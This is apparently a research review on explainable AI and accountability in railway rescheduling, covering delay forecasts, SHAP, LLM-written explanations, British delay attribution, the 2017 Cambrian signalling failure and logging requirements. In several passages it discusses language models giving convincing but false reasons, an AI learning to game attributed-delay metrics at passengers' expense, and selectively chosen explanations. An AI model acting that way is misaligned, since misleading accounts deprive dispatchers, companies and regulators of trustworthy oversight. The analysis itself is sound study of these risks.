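The network's explanations come from attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each link. Nearly 60 per cent of the most heavily weighted links were for trains standing at stations. Nguyen and Li conclude that the network uses congestion at stations as a sign that trains are about to delay each other. But in their other test, they found that shuffling each train's earlier delay raised the average error by 1.44 minutes, while shuffling any other input raised it by no more than 0.02 minutes. The network seems mostly to repeat the last known delay, much as the simple rule does. A dispatcher who saw "congested station" as the reason for such a forecast could easily be misled. Nguyen and Li warn that attention weights show correlation and not necessarily cause.

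*Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) used XGBoost to predict, a month at a time, whether more than about 26 per cent of the trains on a stretch between two stops would be late or cancelled. On an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50 per cent, the model scored 63.4 per cent on data from the month it had learned from, but only 56.5 per cent on future months. A forecast that each stretch would repeat its result from the month before scored about 81 per cent, although over a slightly different period.

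SHAP helped the researchers find out why adding weather inputs made forecasts of future months worse. The importance of those inputs changed a great deal from month to month, while the most stable input in the full model was a measure of how heavily trains had recently used a stretch of track. This is a good use of SHAP, but it explains a model's weakness, not the causes of delay. Bao and colleagues call their tree-based models interpretable, which overstates how easy they are to understand. They tuned XGBoost with 100 to 300 trees. A person can read one tree but hardly the sum of a hundred, which is why they needed SHAP.

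An Austrian project will develop explainable planning of locomotives and crews between July 2025 and June 2027, according to FFG's *ExplAIn-TrAIn-Plan*, an entry in the project database of Austria's research promotion agency. Planners currently choose locomotive types by hand, often from precedent or personal preference. TU Dresden's *ExplAIn-TrAIn-Plan* lists ÖBB-Produktion, part of the Austrian railway group, as the practice partner. These planners work in advance, so they could study an explanation that a dispatcher would have no time to read. The project has not yet published results on explanations.

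None of this railway work reports testing its explanations on controllers. The nearest equivalent is a tram project in Karlsruhe. *Driving Trust and Addressing Ethical Challenges in Transportation through Explainable AI*, a conference presentation by Natalie Bayer, a data scientist who worked on the project, describes how dispatchers reacted to the first mock-up, which suggested where to turn a late tram back early. They asked where the close button was, and one said that it felt like an order. The team then added the inputs behind each suggestion, such as the number of passengers and the time until the next tram, and used SHAP to highlight the most influential ones.

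A student asked 11 dispatchers about the new version. All who answered agreed at least somewhat that they would have time to look at the explanations, and most found them helpful. This is encouraging, but the survey only collected opinions about a mock-up, so it cannot show whether the dispatchers would have noticed a bad suggestion. Bayer points out that drivers report accidents by radio, so the model may never receive the real reason for turning a tram back. When an audience member asked how reliable the explanations were, Bayer did not know how to check.

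### Approximate reasons and their uses

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues object generally to methods like SHAP, which explain an already trained model. They write that such an explanation is "a representation of the model's reasoning, not the reality". They are especially wary of SHAP when the model's inputs are correlated (tend to change together).

Many inputs on a railway change together, such as lateness and crowding. To separate their effects, common versions of SHAP score combinations such as a train that is twenty minutes late but has an ordinary number of passengers. Real traffic data may contain almost no such trains, so a trained model's score for one would be little better than a guess, and that guess goes into the average. Other versions of SHAP avoid unlikely combinations, but they can then give credit to an input that the model does not use, merely because it changes along with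 one that the model does use. A learned model might have the problem with unlikely combinations, but the formula for L and E does not, since it is valid for any numbers.

The Alstom engineers still see a use for these methods. Data scientists and experts already use them to debug and validate railway models, including ones that recognise signals or wheel defects, and investigators can use them to look for the causes of an incident. An approximate explanation is good enough for such work because it only has to suggest what to examine next. If SHAP attributed a surprisingly large share of a decision to the train number, an engineer might suspect that the model had learned to favour one company. The engineer could test this in an afternoon by changing the number and running the model again to see whether the decision changed.

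A dispatcher with ten seconds cannot carry out that test. The evidence on whether explanations help people in that position is mixed. Bayer cites an experiment in which 48 Siemens factory workers checked pictures of electronic products with an AI's help. Workers who also saw which part of the picture had influenced the AI did significantly better than those who saw only its score. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when those decisions were wrong, and notes that user studies often produce inconsistent results.

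The difference may be because the factory workers could look at the highlighted spot and check for a defect themselves. A dispatcher could similarly check "L has 200 passengers", perhaps by asking the train's crew, but could not check an attribution such as "L's passengers: −280". For live decisions, a screen should therefore show the inputs and the cost of the alternative, with attributions reserved for engineers and investigators.

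### Reasons written by language models

A language model can turn hard-to-read solver output into a sentence, but it may write a convincing sentence even when it lacks the facts. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* that a language model asked directly to explain an optimiser's result may wrongly call the user's alternative impossible, or refer to constraints without naming them.

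One explanation method uses a solver to find the reasons for a decision. The program turns the user's question into a constraint, and the solver searches for a plan that satisfies it and is at least as good as the original by the solver's objective. If none exists, the solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The program arranges these in a graph, describes each in plain language, and passes the graph to a language model, which writes the answer.

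For the two trains, the program would look for a plan with E first and no more than 480 passenger-minutes of delay. The conflict would contain these facts: E arrives at 10:03, L must enter at least two minutes later, L needs eight minutes to cross, and L has 200 passengers. Together they mean that L is delayed by three minutes, for a total of 600 passenger-minutes, which exceeds the limit. A language model could turn that into two sentences.

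Even this answer explains only why sending E first gives a figure above 480, not where the 480 comes from. The 480 depends on E's speed. If E needed four minutes to cross instead of five, sending L first would also give 600, and the two orders would tie.

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on project schedules and university degree plans. The language model gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors with the graph than without it. In most cases, producing the explanation took less time than solving the original problem. They have not tried the method on train rescheduling, where the deadline is much tighter.

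Readers do not reliably catch false reasons. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 people and a program that made bail decisions based on race and gender. Participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program when it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were equally bad with or without the explanation. A second language model is not a sufficient check either, since both models may rate the same false reason as plausible. ENYSE's design, in which one language model challenges another's proposal, would need a solver or some other source of facts to settle the argument.

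Khan requires explanations to be faithful, meaning that every claim in them is verifiable against the scheduler's constraints and decisions. A language model may rephrase the solver's findings but must not add to them. Software could partly enforce this by comparing every number, train and constraint in the text with the solver's output, and using a fixed template instead if anything did not match.

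Khan tested what goes wrong without such a link by comparing the solver's reasons with those of a simpler program that only inspected the finished satellite schedule. For two of seven impossible requests, the simpler program reported an obstacle that had made no difference. In all three cases with two joint causes, it reported only one. Khan considers the missing causes the more serious failure, but the false causes seem worse because they could lead an operator to make a change that has no effect. An operator who acted on the incomplete reason would still have succeeded, since removing either obstacle was enough in those cases. Khan designed the single schedule used in the test to contain such combinations, so the error rates are of little use for predicting how often these failures occur in ordinary schedules.

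Claims about causes need a different check. Suppose the screen shows that L went first because it was fuller. The program can test this by reducing L's passengers from 200 to 120, the same number as E, and solving again. If E is running as expected, E now goes first, so the reason holds. But if E is a minute later, L still goes first, and the reason appears false. E's lateness also appears false as a reason when tested alone, because L's 200 passengers are enough to put it first. A check that changes one input at a time would therefore reject two true reasons. The program also has to change both inputs together. E then goes first, which shows that L's priority depended on at least one of the two reasons being present.

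The language model may also turn the question into the wrong constraints. "Why didn't you hold E?" and "why didn't you hold E at the previous station?" require different constraints, and a correct answer to one would be false for the other. To avoid this, the screen could show the comparison, for example "compared with E entering the shared section first".

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the railway. If the program has the wrong passenger figure for L, as in the school train example, "E went first because L was nearly empty" correctly describes how the program made the decision, even though L was not nearly empty.

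Selective reasons are harder still to detect. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022), on the allocation of office desks, points out that one schedule can have several sound explanations. If Alice has a desk both because of a confidential meeting and because of her working group, the program can tell a disappointed colleague about the working group and leave out the meeting. An infrastructure manager could likewise choose reasons that protect a train company's commercial secrets, or give E's owner the reason least likely to provoke a complaint. The explanation would still pass a check against the solver. E's owner would have a better chance of finding the missing reason if it could propose an alternative and have the regulator run the comparison.

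## Delay codes and the reasons passengers are given

Britain already has a procedure for disputing whether a train should have waited. Under delay attribution, the infrastructure manager, Network Rail, must identify a cause and a responsible party for every delay above a certain size, and the result affects payments between it and the train companies. The Delay Attribution Board's *Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2025) covers train-order decisions made by people and by older automation such as ARS. It has no code for advice from an AI, but it shows fairly clearly how a delay caused by a poor recommendation would be attributed. Passengers see almost none of this process and get only a short reason, a forecast, and some compensation if they arrive late enough.

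### From a late train to a code

A computer system called TRUST compares each train's times with the timetable at fixed recording points. If a train passes one point on time and the next three minutes late, TRUST registers three minutes of delay and flags it for explanation. Delays below a threshold do not count towards payments, and staff investigate them only when necessary, for example to complete a chain of knock-on delays. The rules do not set the threshold, though their worked examples trace delays of three minutes. A program that held one company's trains for a minute or two at a time could therefore delay them by many hours a year in total and prompt few investigations.

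For larger delays, Network Rail's staff open an incident with a title, a two-character code, a responsible manager and room for free text. The first letter of the code gives the type of cause and, by default, the party responsible. Codes beginning with I or J are for infrastructure faults, which are attributed to Network Rail. M is for train faults, which are attributed to the train company, and O is for Network Rail's own operating decisions. Network Rail is also responsible for unexplained delays by default, so somebody has to answer for them. But if Network Rail has reasonable grounds to think that a company caused a delay, and the company cannot immediately explain it, the delay is attributed to the company.

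Knock-on delays have codes beginning with Y, which describe how one late train affected another. The delay minutes, however, are assigned to the incident that made the first train late. If several incidents made it late, the one that contributed most to its lateness at that point gets all the minutes, and incidents that contributed equally share them.

The rules give the example of a train from Plymouth to York. It loses 10 minutes to a vehicle defect, 3 more because it has missed its slot, and 8 to a signal failure near Derby. It then waits 4 minutes outside Sheffield for a platform. That wait is attributed to the defect because the defect caused more of the earlier delay than the signal failure did, 13 minutes compared with 8. If the train had been only 5 minutes late leaving Birmingham, the wait would be attributed to the signal failure, and so to Network Rail.

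### The price of sending E first

Suppose a faulty door has made the express, E, 10 minutes late. The signaller sends it onto the shared section ahead of the regional train, L, which loses 3 minutes. Further on, L delays an oncoming train, M, by 3 minutes. The three trains belong to different companies, and none of them makes up any time.

| Finding about the train order | Code for L's wait | Minutes for E's company | Minutes for Network Rail |
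|---|---|---|---|
| It followed the instructions, and the other order would have been no better | Y code | 16 | 0 |
| It followed general instructions, but the other order would have caused less delay | OA | 10 | 6 |
| It broke the instructions | OB | 10 | 6 |

Some junctions have specific instructions about which train goes first. Others have only a general aim, such as protecting the punctuality percentage, and a reviewer then has to judge the signaller's choice. The rules suggest asking whether anyone can demonstrate what would have happened with the trains in the other order, whether the control centre can explain why it did not choose the alternative, and whether the decision would seem right if one company ran all the trains. Network Rail's staff are therefore already expected to give contrastive explanations, and their decisions are expected to pass a simple test of fairness between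 companies.

In this case, sending L first would have delayed E by 4 minutes and saved L and M a total of 6, so with hindsight the signaller chose wrongly. But under the rules, it also matters whether the signaller could realistically have taken later events into account, and someone who saw only the junction might not have known about M. An optimiser that can force the other order and solve the problem again would help to establish whether the choice was wrong with hindsight. It would help to establish what the signaller could have taken into account only if it had saved the information visible to them at the time.

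Reviewers must also judge a decision by the aim of the instruction. If the aim is punctuality, it makes no difference that L was carrying 200 people and E 120.

### Who pays and who has a reason to object

The payments follow what the rules call the star model, with Network Rail in the middle. L's company deals only with Network Rail, which is responsible to it for the effects of other companies' trains, so it does not claim from E's company.

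Suppose each minute of delay that one company's incident causes to another company's train is worth £50. If the door is to blame for all the delay, E's company pays Network Rail £300, and Network Rail pays £150 each to the companies that run L and M. If the signaller is to blame, Network Rail makes the same two payments but receives nothing from E's company. The real scheme compares performance over a period with agreed benchmarks, so delays aren't billed individually, but the direction of the payments is similar.

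L's company receives £150 either way, so it has no financial reason to ask why its train had to wait, unless the payments fall well short of what the delays cost it. E's company has £300 at stake, and it gains by arguing that its own train should *not* have gone first. Disputes over attribution are therefore a poor way to discover that an infrastructure manager keeps favouring one company.

When companies do object, they are expected under the rules to state exactly what they are challenging and why. *Proposal for Change 119* (2023), a set of contract changes approved by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), lists the evidence that counts, including information from signallers, train companies and Network Rail. A log from a dispatching program would presumably count as information from Network Rail. If Network Rail finds that a company was responsible but misses the contractual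 deadline for reassigning the delay, the delay stays assigned to Network Rail. Rail Delivery Group's *Claims Resolution under the Track Access Contract* (2026) advises companies on how to escalate claims in which Network Rail still disputes liability.

In 2021 the government's Williams-Shapps Plan for Rail criticised the industry for employing almost 400 people full-time to argue about whose fault a delay was. According to TransportXtra's *More clarity needed over rail contract incentives says ORR*, the regulator replied that new contracts, under which the government takes the revenue risk, would not allow the railway to scrap delay attribution or cut it back much.

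### Where a poor AI recommendation would fall

The rules have a separate flowchart for train-order decisions carried out by ARS or a traffic management system. It covers whether the timetable entry was in the system and complete, whether the trains ran in the right order, and whether somebody could have reduced the delay by stepping in. Depending on the answers, the delay may get code OH for a software problem, a Q code for a timetable error, or OC or OD, which point to the signaller or to Network Rail's control staff. Equipment breakdowns have an infrastructure code.

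A program like ADA-PMB only recommends, so a dispatcher who accepts a bad recommendation has still made the decision, and the delay would most likely be coded OA, OB or OD. OH would describe the cause better, but the flowchart leads to it only when the software itself set the order of the trains.

The Austrian prototype acts when a countdown runs out, so in that case the software would have set the order. But the dispatcher could have stepped in, and the flowchart includes a question about that, so the delay might still be put down to a person.

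All these codes make Network Rail responsible, so the choice between them affects what Network Rail learns but not what train companies receive. If most bad recommendations appear under OA, the totals will make the software look better than it is and the dispatchers look worse than they are. Individual dispatchers have some protection because, under the rules' statement of good practice, staff should record roles or job titles instead of names.

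In many cases, the delay codes would not show that software was involved. For example, the recommender proposed "E first" without passenger figures for L. If the instruction at that junction is to protect punctuality, a reviewer might well find that the decision complied and that the other order would have been no better. L's three-minute delay would then be attributed to the faulty door, and the code would not show that a program gave the advice or that it lacked data.

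When Network Rail and the train companies agree a recovery plan for a larger disruption, the cancellations in it belong to the original incident, even those that take place after the line has reopened. The reason given in the rules is that people can rarely predict when an incident will end. This sensibly protects staff who plan under pressure, but it would also protect a program that routinely cancelled too many trains. A company that stays away from the planning without a legitimate explanation counts as having agreed to the plan. If software produced a new plan every few minutes, companies could be bound by plans that nobody had time to read.

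A modest remedy would be to add a field to each incident showing whether a program gave advice, which version it was and whether staff followed it. Any company with access to the tracks can propose a change to the rules. The proposal then needs consultation and approval from the regulator and the Delay Attribution Board, which has an independent chair and members from Network Rail and the train companies. The board has adapted the rules to new software before, adding traffic management systems to the flowchart in 2017. The changes that took effect in September 2025 rewrote the definition of knock-on delay but did not alter the rules on train order.

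### What reaches the platform

Passengers need a reason while they are waiting, but attributing a delay can take much longer. The rules include holding codes for incidents still under investigation, and a code may change after a dispute. An announcement therefore often has to rely on a first guess, which is not corrected for those passengers later.

Codes also make poor explanations for outsiders. Some websites show them directly, so a passenger may read that a train was cancelled "with reason code TH", which means a problem with the conductor or train manager. Even the official descriptions can mislead. The description of one code, for miscellaneous objects on the track, excluded leaves, but elsewhere the rules required staff to use that code when compacted leaves jammed a set of points. ORR's *Amendments to the April 2025 Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2025) shortened the description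 and added a warning that such descriptions are only a general overview.

Passengers lose the most information when an announcement gives the original cause but leaves out the decision. Passengers on L might hear that a fault on another train has delayed them. That is true, and the attribution rules would also assign the delay to that fault if the signaller chose correctly. The fault explains why somebody had to choose between L and E, but not why L waited. An announcement could include the choice in a few more words, such as "we are letting a late express pass, which will delay us by about three minutes".

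Passengers could use such a reason later, when deciding whether to complain or whether to trust a tight connection again.

Delay attribution does not count the time passengers lose by missing a connection. Suppose 30 passengers on L want to change to an hourly train, which leaves on time just before they reach the platform. They lose 1,800 passenger-minutes, but the hourly train is not delayed, so it needs no delay code in TRUST. If it waits three minutes for them, that delay needs a code. When the wait follows a policy agreed with Network Rail, the minutes are normally attributed to whatever made L late. When the train company's control staff authorise the wait outside that policy, the minutes are attributed to their own company. An AI system that learned to minimise attributed delay would therefore learn not to hold the train.

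### Information and compensation

EU Regulation 2021/782 on rail passengers' rights requires train companies or station managers to keep passengers informed about a delay and the expected departure and arrival times, as soon as they have the information. When a delay of an hour or more is likely, passengers can choose between a refund and continuing their journey, if necessary by another route. The duty to inform does not include telling the passengers on L why E went first.

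Compensation depends mainly on the length of the delay. Railway Supply's *DB delay compensation falls but remains far above 2019* lists the current rates as 25 per cent of the ticket price for delays from 60 minutes and 50 per cent for delays above 120 minutes. It reports about 6.2 million claims to Deutsche Bahn for 2025, three times as many as in 2019.

Fault still matters in some cases, because the regulation exempts companies from paying compensation for delays caused by some events outside their control, such as extreme weather or people on the track. The exemption does not cover mistakes by the infrastructure manager or another train company. If a dispatcher accepted a bad recommendation and L arrived an hour late as a result, L's company would still have to compensate its passengers, and could not avoid this by blaming the infrastructure manager's software.

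British train companies compensate passengers for shorter delays than the EU minimum requires. Under Delay Repay, the scheme most of them use, passengers typically get back a quarter of a single fare after 15 minutes, half after 30 and all of it after an hour, whatever the cause. For an hour's delay, the EU minimum is a quarter of the fare, or €10 on a €40 ticket. East Midlands Railway's *EMR Delay Repay Continuous Improvement Report 25-26* quotes the code of practice that obliges companies to make information about compensation clearly available before the journey and when passengers book. The regulator has also penalised a company for giving passengers poor information during the 2018 timetable collapse.

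According to ORR's *Delay compensation claims* (2026), British train companies closed 9.1 million claims in the year to March 2026. They probably could not have investigated fault in each one. When compensation depends on the length of the delay, passengers don't have to understand delay codes or wait for two companies to agree who was at fault. The rule also counts the passenger's delay rather than the train's, so the 30 people who missed their connection could claim for an hour although no train was more than a few minutes late.

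The same rule gives railways little reason to explain themselves. Passengers receive the same compensation whether the decision that delayed them was bad or unavoidable, and they receive nothing for short delays, however often they happen. A commuter on L who is delayed three minutes every morning by the same express will never qualify. That commuter needs to know the rule that decides the order of the two trains, but no compensation form includes a request for it.

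### Deutsche Bahn's forecasts

Deutsche Bahn has used an automatic forecaster since 2018. Control centres can also enter forecasts by hand, according to *Verspätungsvorhersagen* (2025), an article from the Berlin passengers' association IGEB. If they know that a door fault will take ten minutes to fix, they can add ten minutes to the train's expected delay.

In 2026 Deutsche Bahn set out to improve these forecasts with AI. Sina's *德国铁路引入AI预测晚点！未来列车是否准时，人工智能提前告诉你* (2026), an unsigned second-hand account, describes a test of a system that predicts delays minutes to hours ahead, using engineering works, weather, past train running and network load. It gives no accuracy figures. According to Deutsche Bahn's slides, *Reisendeninformation* (2026), part of the programme involves checking automatic forecasts against manual ones and piloting automatic overrides.

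Letting software override staff forecasts could remove entries that staff forgot to update, but it could also remove the one piece of information the software lacks. Software that has no data on E's door may treat the extra ten minutes as a mistake. Before allowing overrides, Deutsche Bahn could save the staff and software forecasts for each train and compare them with the actual arrival, looking separately at cases where staff knew about a fault.

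Passengers see the forecasts in the DB Navigator app, on station displays and on screens in trains. heise online's *Forecasting machine* reports that Deutsche Bahn wants to announce cancelled stops on long-distance trains at least 60 minutes ahead, compared with 11 minutes at the time. The earlier notice would help passengers who have not left home yet.

A German government reply published by the Bundestag (2026) in August gives the company's targets for December 2026, which are a forecast quality above 74 per cent for its delayed trains and timely notice of more than 90 per cent of cancelled stops. Counting only delayed trains makes the first target more demanding. In February 2026, 59.4 per cent of long-distance trains were less than six minutes late, so a program that always predicted "on time" would have looked right for most of them. But the 74 per cent target means little unless we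 know how many minutes out a forecast may be and how long before arrival it has to be right. A forecast made two minutes before the train arrives is easy to get right but of little use. It would also help to know how often the AI beats the assumption that a train will stay as late as it is now, since a Dutch neural network failed to beat it.

The target for cancelled stops also requires a record of when each announcement went out. Bao and colleagues had no such record for the Dutch network, so they could not separate cancellations planned in advance from sudden ones and counted them all as delays.

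heise online adds that Deutsche Bahn wants to avoid sudden jumps in its forecasts. Passengers would welcome that, but a jump can also be accurate. If a dispatcher decides at 10:01 to hold L, its forecast ought to change at 10:01. The only way to avoid the jump is to predict the dispatcher's decision.

A good forecaster may well learn to do this. If dispatchers usually send late expresses first at this junction, it could issue a forecast at 9:50 that L will be three minutes late, with the true explanation that E is approaching and expresses normally go first there. That explanation supports the forecast, but it doesn't justify holding L, because the habit might be unfair or inefficient. The forecast could even reinforce the habit. By 10:01 the passengers on L have been warned, and a dispatcher who sees the forecast may find it easier to let L wait as announced than to prove the forecast wrong.

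## The 2017 loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed restrictions that a signalling computer should have sent them. A screen in the control room showed the restrictions as in force. The computer ran conventional software, with no AI, and did not choose between trains, so this was a safety failure and not a scheduling one. The case matters for rescheduling because investigators had to work out what the program had done without some of its records, which staff had deleted. Anyone who asks months later why train L waited for train E could face the same problem.

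### The restart and the missing restrictions

The line has no signals beside the track. Since 2011 it has used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, in which a computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. Both appear on a screen in the cab, and equipment on the train enforces the speed. Signallers at Machynlleth enter temporary speed restrictions in a second system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. Seven of these restrictions were in force in October 2017, all to give people at level crossings enough warning of approaching trains.

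*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the final report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), reconstructs the events. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself because a train had requested permission for track already allocated to another. Such defensive restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each one erased the temporary speed restrictions from its memory, and GEST should then have sent them again, but this time it did not. The signallers saw no sign of a fault and let trains run again at about 23:19.

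The next morning, the first three drivers over the line reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the cab display. Drivers also receive the restrictions in a weekly notice and must report any that the display leaves out. The driver probably noticed the fault because of this notice, since it reached drivers without passing through GEST.

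A signalling technician found that no train was receiving temporary restrictions. After several restarts failed to help, the technician called the supplier, Ansaldo STS, which is now part of Hitachi. The technician cleared GEST's database on the advice of Ansaldo's engineer, and staff re-entered the restrictions by hand. A test train showed that the restrictions were reaching the cab, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

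### Why the flags stayed green

After every restart, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list and, if the two matched, click a button to let trains run. A green flag meant the radio block centre held the restriction, and a red flag meant something was wrong. After the restart on 19 October, the flags were green, the restrictions matched the list and the button worked.

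The check failed because of how Ansaldo had built GEST. One part of the program exchanged data with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. A third part, between them, carried data from one to the other and compared the two sides, but it had stopped, probably when it tried to read a corrupted database. The two outer parts tested their own links every half second and found them working, but nothing monitored the middle part. The terminal received only changes, and since none arrived, it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart.

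One small clue to the failure was that the flags all came back green at once, instead of turning red, disappearing and coming back one by one as they normally did. Signallers did not have to watch for this. The other was an error message that appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, but neither the staff's training nor the manual explained it. When RAIB published its findings, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, stressed that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to signallers.

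European specifications required the highest safety integrity level, 4, for speed restrictions, but Ansaldo had designed GEST to level 2 and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could not do so, because the part of the program the signallers were checking also supplied the data on their screen.

A dispatcher who approves an AI's recommendations could be in the same position. If the program froze and left "E first" on the screen, the dispatcher might consider the advice carefully and still approve an outdated plan. The screen should therefore show the age of its data and withdraw a recommendation once the data is too old. Comparing the program's traffic data with the interlocking's record of routes would add an independent check.

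### How the fault passed every review

Ansaldo's design documents required the display to match the radio block centre, but did not require the data for the signallers' check to travel by a separate path. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. According to RAIB, the Spanish team probably did not know that the check depended on separate paths. The hazard analysis listed a wrong display as a danger, but did not include the possibility that one fault could both lose the restrictions and hide the loss. The relevant test did not cover such a fault.

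Ansaldo based much of its safety case on a French high-speed line that was still under development. On that line, track maintenance staff had the GEST terminal, so signallers would have had to ask them for a check after each restart. For convenience, the French project later switched to memory that keeps the restrictions through a restart, which incidentally removed the danger. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but thought it unnecessary because the signallers there were checking the screen.

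The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It raised a comment in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo sent a review by the French railway SNCF, and the assessor closed the comment before the French design was final. As the client, Network Rail should have helped define the requirements and checked the safety documents. RAIB concludes that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to review GEST's detailed requirements rigorously, and it had not asked its expert groups or the assessor to do so.

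Each organisation thus had some reason to believe that another had done the check. *Redefining rail systems verification and validation* (Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas, 2022) describes a wider problem. Specialists around the world now design railway software, and it reaches local staff as a "black box" that those staff understand less well than the simpler equipment it replaces. An infrastructure manager that buys a rescheduling program can reduce this risk by stating in the contract which errors it expects dispatchers to catch. The supplier would then have to show that dispatchers receive the information they need to do so.

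### What the investigators could not establish

RAIB at first monitored the inquiries by Network Rail and Ansaldo, then opened its own in February 2018, after important evidence had been lost. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), nobody had copied GEST's event log or database before staff cleared the system to get trains running. GEST saved the event log only on command, and neither Network Rail nor Ansaldo had told staff what to keep. The technician and the engineer saved the log of a separate maintenance system because such logs had been useful before. Data from the trains' recorders also survived and showed that the trains had received no temporary speed restrictions.

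Investigators also found few records of the original design work for GEST, which Ansaldo had developed years earlier for a Spanish high-speed line. Ansaldo's engineers had to work out how GEST operated from the software itself, and they built a replica of the Welsh system in a French laboratory. They recreated the failure in August 2018, ten months after the incident. Testing showed that stopping the middle part of the program produced the same symptoms, and that a mismatched identifier in the database could stop that part.

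The technician's improvised tests on the day support this explanation. One of the two GEST servers had shown an error message that the laboratory later reproduced with a corrupted database, and the other had restarted once its database was empty. But RAIB could not confirm that corruption was the cause or find out how it might have happened. A power fault, electromagnetic interference or a timing problem remains possible. More faults will fit the evidence when less of it survives, and *Investigating Software Failures* (Brown, 2021), a set of slides by an RAIB inspector, warns that finding one fault that fits does not rule out others.

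The gaps could also have harmed the signallers. The evidence that the flags were green came from the laboratory tests and from staff who looked at the screen the next day, when Ansaldo's engineer asked. If the tests had failed to reproduce the fault, someone might have concluded that the signallers had clicked the button without looking. Investigators also could not have relied on GEST alone. Brown shows that a GEST log (presumably not the one that staff lost) wrongly recorded that the radio block centre held the restrictions, while the maintenance log showed that it did not. A program's own log can repeat the program's error, so investigators need a second record from a separate system.

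The supplier had to run the laboratory tests, because nobody could recreate the failure on a working railway. RAIB reviewed the results and asked for more tests, and it reports that every organisation cooperated freely. But the inquiry still depended heavily on a company whose product was the suspected cause. A contract for rescheduling software should require the supplier to keep design records and working copies of the software for as long as the system is in use, and to run any tests investigators request, with the investigators present. Product liability law determines whether the supplier must also compensate anyone.

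RAIB investigates to improve safety and states that nobody should use its reports to assign blame. That probably makes witnesses more open, but it leaves a regulator or court to decide who should answer for a failure. The surviving documents show which requirement was missing and which organisations reviewed the design, but not why Ansaldo's hazard analysis missed the shared weakness. RAIB did not try to establish the exact circumstances, because every organisation's processes had since changed. The evidence would therefore support criticism of the organisations much better than blame for any individual.

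### What changed afterwards

At first, staff entered all restrictions by hand after each restart and sent out a test train. Later they carried out a second restart and checked the result against the maintenance log. Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the regulator ORR, reports that the permanent repair, memory that survives a restart, has been in use at the radio block centre since May 2022, more than four years after the incident.

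Network Rail tested the new system to show that this particular failure could not recur. The wider case for the software rests on compliance with development standards, because testing can't guarantee that software will always work. This is normal practice, but Bearfield and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly proved a link between following such standards and a system's failure rate.

RAIB also recommended that Network Rail have a mandatory procedure for its role as a client. Stewart (2023) reports that the industry body RSSB responded with a new standard and that ORR closed the recommendation. RSSB's *New standard helps software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m* credits the standard with a significant reduction in software-related incidents but gives no incident figures.

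The response on keeping evidence was weaker. RAIB had recommended a procedure for saving data on the Cambrian lines, with new equipment if appropriate. Network Rail replied that no suitable data logger existed and that a separate project to add one would be long and costly (Stewart, 2020). ORR closed the recommendation the following year, based on a written instruction to extract data before restarting systems that do not save it automatically (Stewart, 2021). An instruction is better than improvisation, but to follow it a technician still has to delay the restart while trains are standing.

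### A minimum record for rescheduling software

The Cambrian investigators needed to know what data each system held, what the signallers saw and what the trains received. Anyone reconstructing a rescheduling decision would also need to know how the program compared the alternatives. For L and E, the record should contain at least the following.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of the inputs, with the age of each | Did the program know that L had 200 passengers? |
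| Version of the program and of any learned model | Which software produced the advice? |
| Objective function and weights | Did it count train-minutes or passenger-minutes? |
| Options considered, with their costs | Did it compare L first with E first, and how close were they? |
| Recommendation as displayed | What could the dispatcher see, including warnings? |
| Human response | Did the dispatcher approve, refuse or let a countdown run out? |
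| Time stamps from a common clock | How long did the dispatcher have to decide? |
| Routes set, from the interlocking's log | Did the trains run in the approved order? |

An analyst who has the inputs, version and weights can run the program again, but the result may differ. A solver that stops after 60 seconds searches further on a faster computer and may find a different plan. The infrastructure manager therefore has to save the original options and recommendation as well.

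The software should save all this automatically, on a separate system that a restart cannot erase. Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. A program that runs once a minute and saves a 5-megabyte record each time would produce about 7 gigabytes a day for one control area. Design records also need to be kept for years, since the failure on the Cambrian line happened six years after the signalling system entered service.

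### When the software learns or changes often

Ansaldo's engineers could stop one part of GEST and watch what happened, and RAIB could trace the fault to a missing requirement. A learned model may contain no such faulty part, and nobody writes a requirement for each decision it learns to make. Its most important design records are therefore the training data, the rule that determined the correct answers and the results of tests before release. For Josyula's models, an investigator would need the older program that supplied those answers.

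Brown stresses that laboratory tests must use the correct version of the software. If a supplier retrained a model every week, it would release more than 40 versions in the ten months that Ansaldo took to recreate the Cambrian failure. An investigator who received only the latest version might find that it recommended sending L first and wrongly conclude that the dispatcher had ignored good advice.

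RSSB has begun to consider this problem. In an interview with Shooter in *Artificial intelligence*, a colleague at RSSB asks how the industry can set a baseline for a product that evolves and track what changed and when. For rescheduling, the simplest answer is to release models in numbered versions and archive each one with its training data and the software needed to run it. A model that kept learning in service would have to save its internal state with each decision.

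Language models could be harder to preserve. A design such as ENYSE's may give different answers to the same question, so the record would need to include the full exchange between its two models and any settings that control randomness. If an outside company hosts the models, it may also withdraw a version before an investigation starts. The infrastructure manager would need a contractual right to keep that version available, or it could have to answer for advice that nobody can reproduce.

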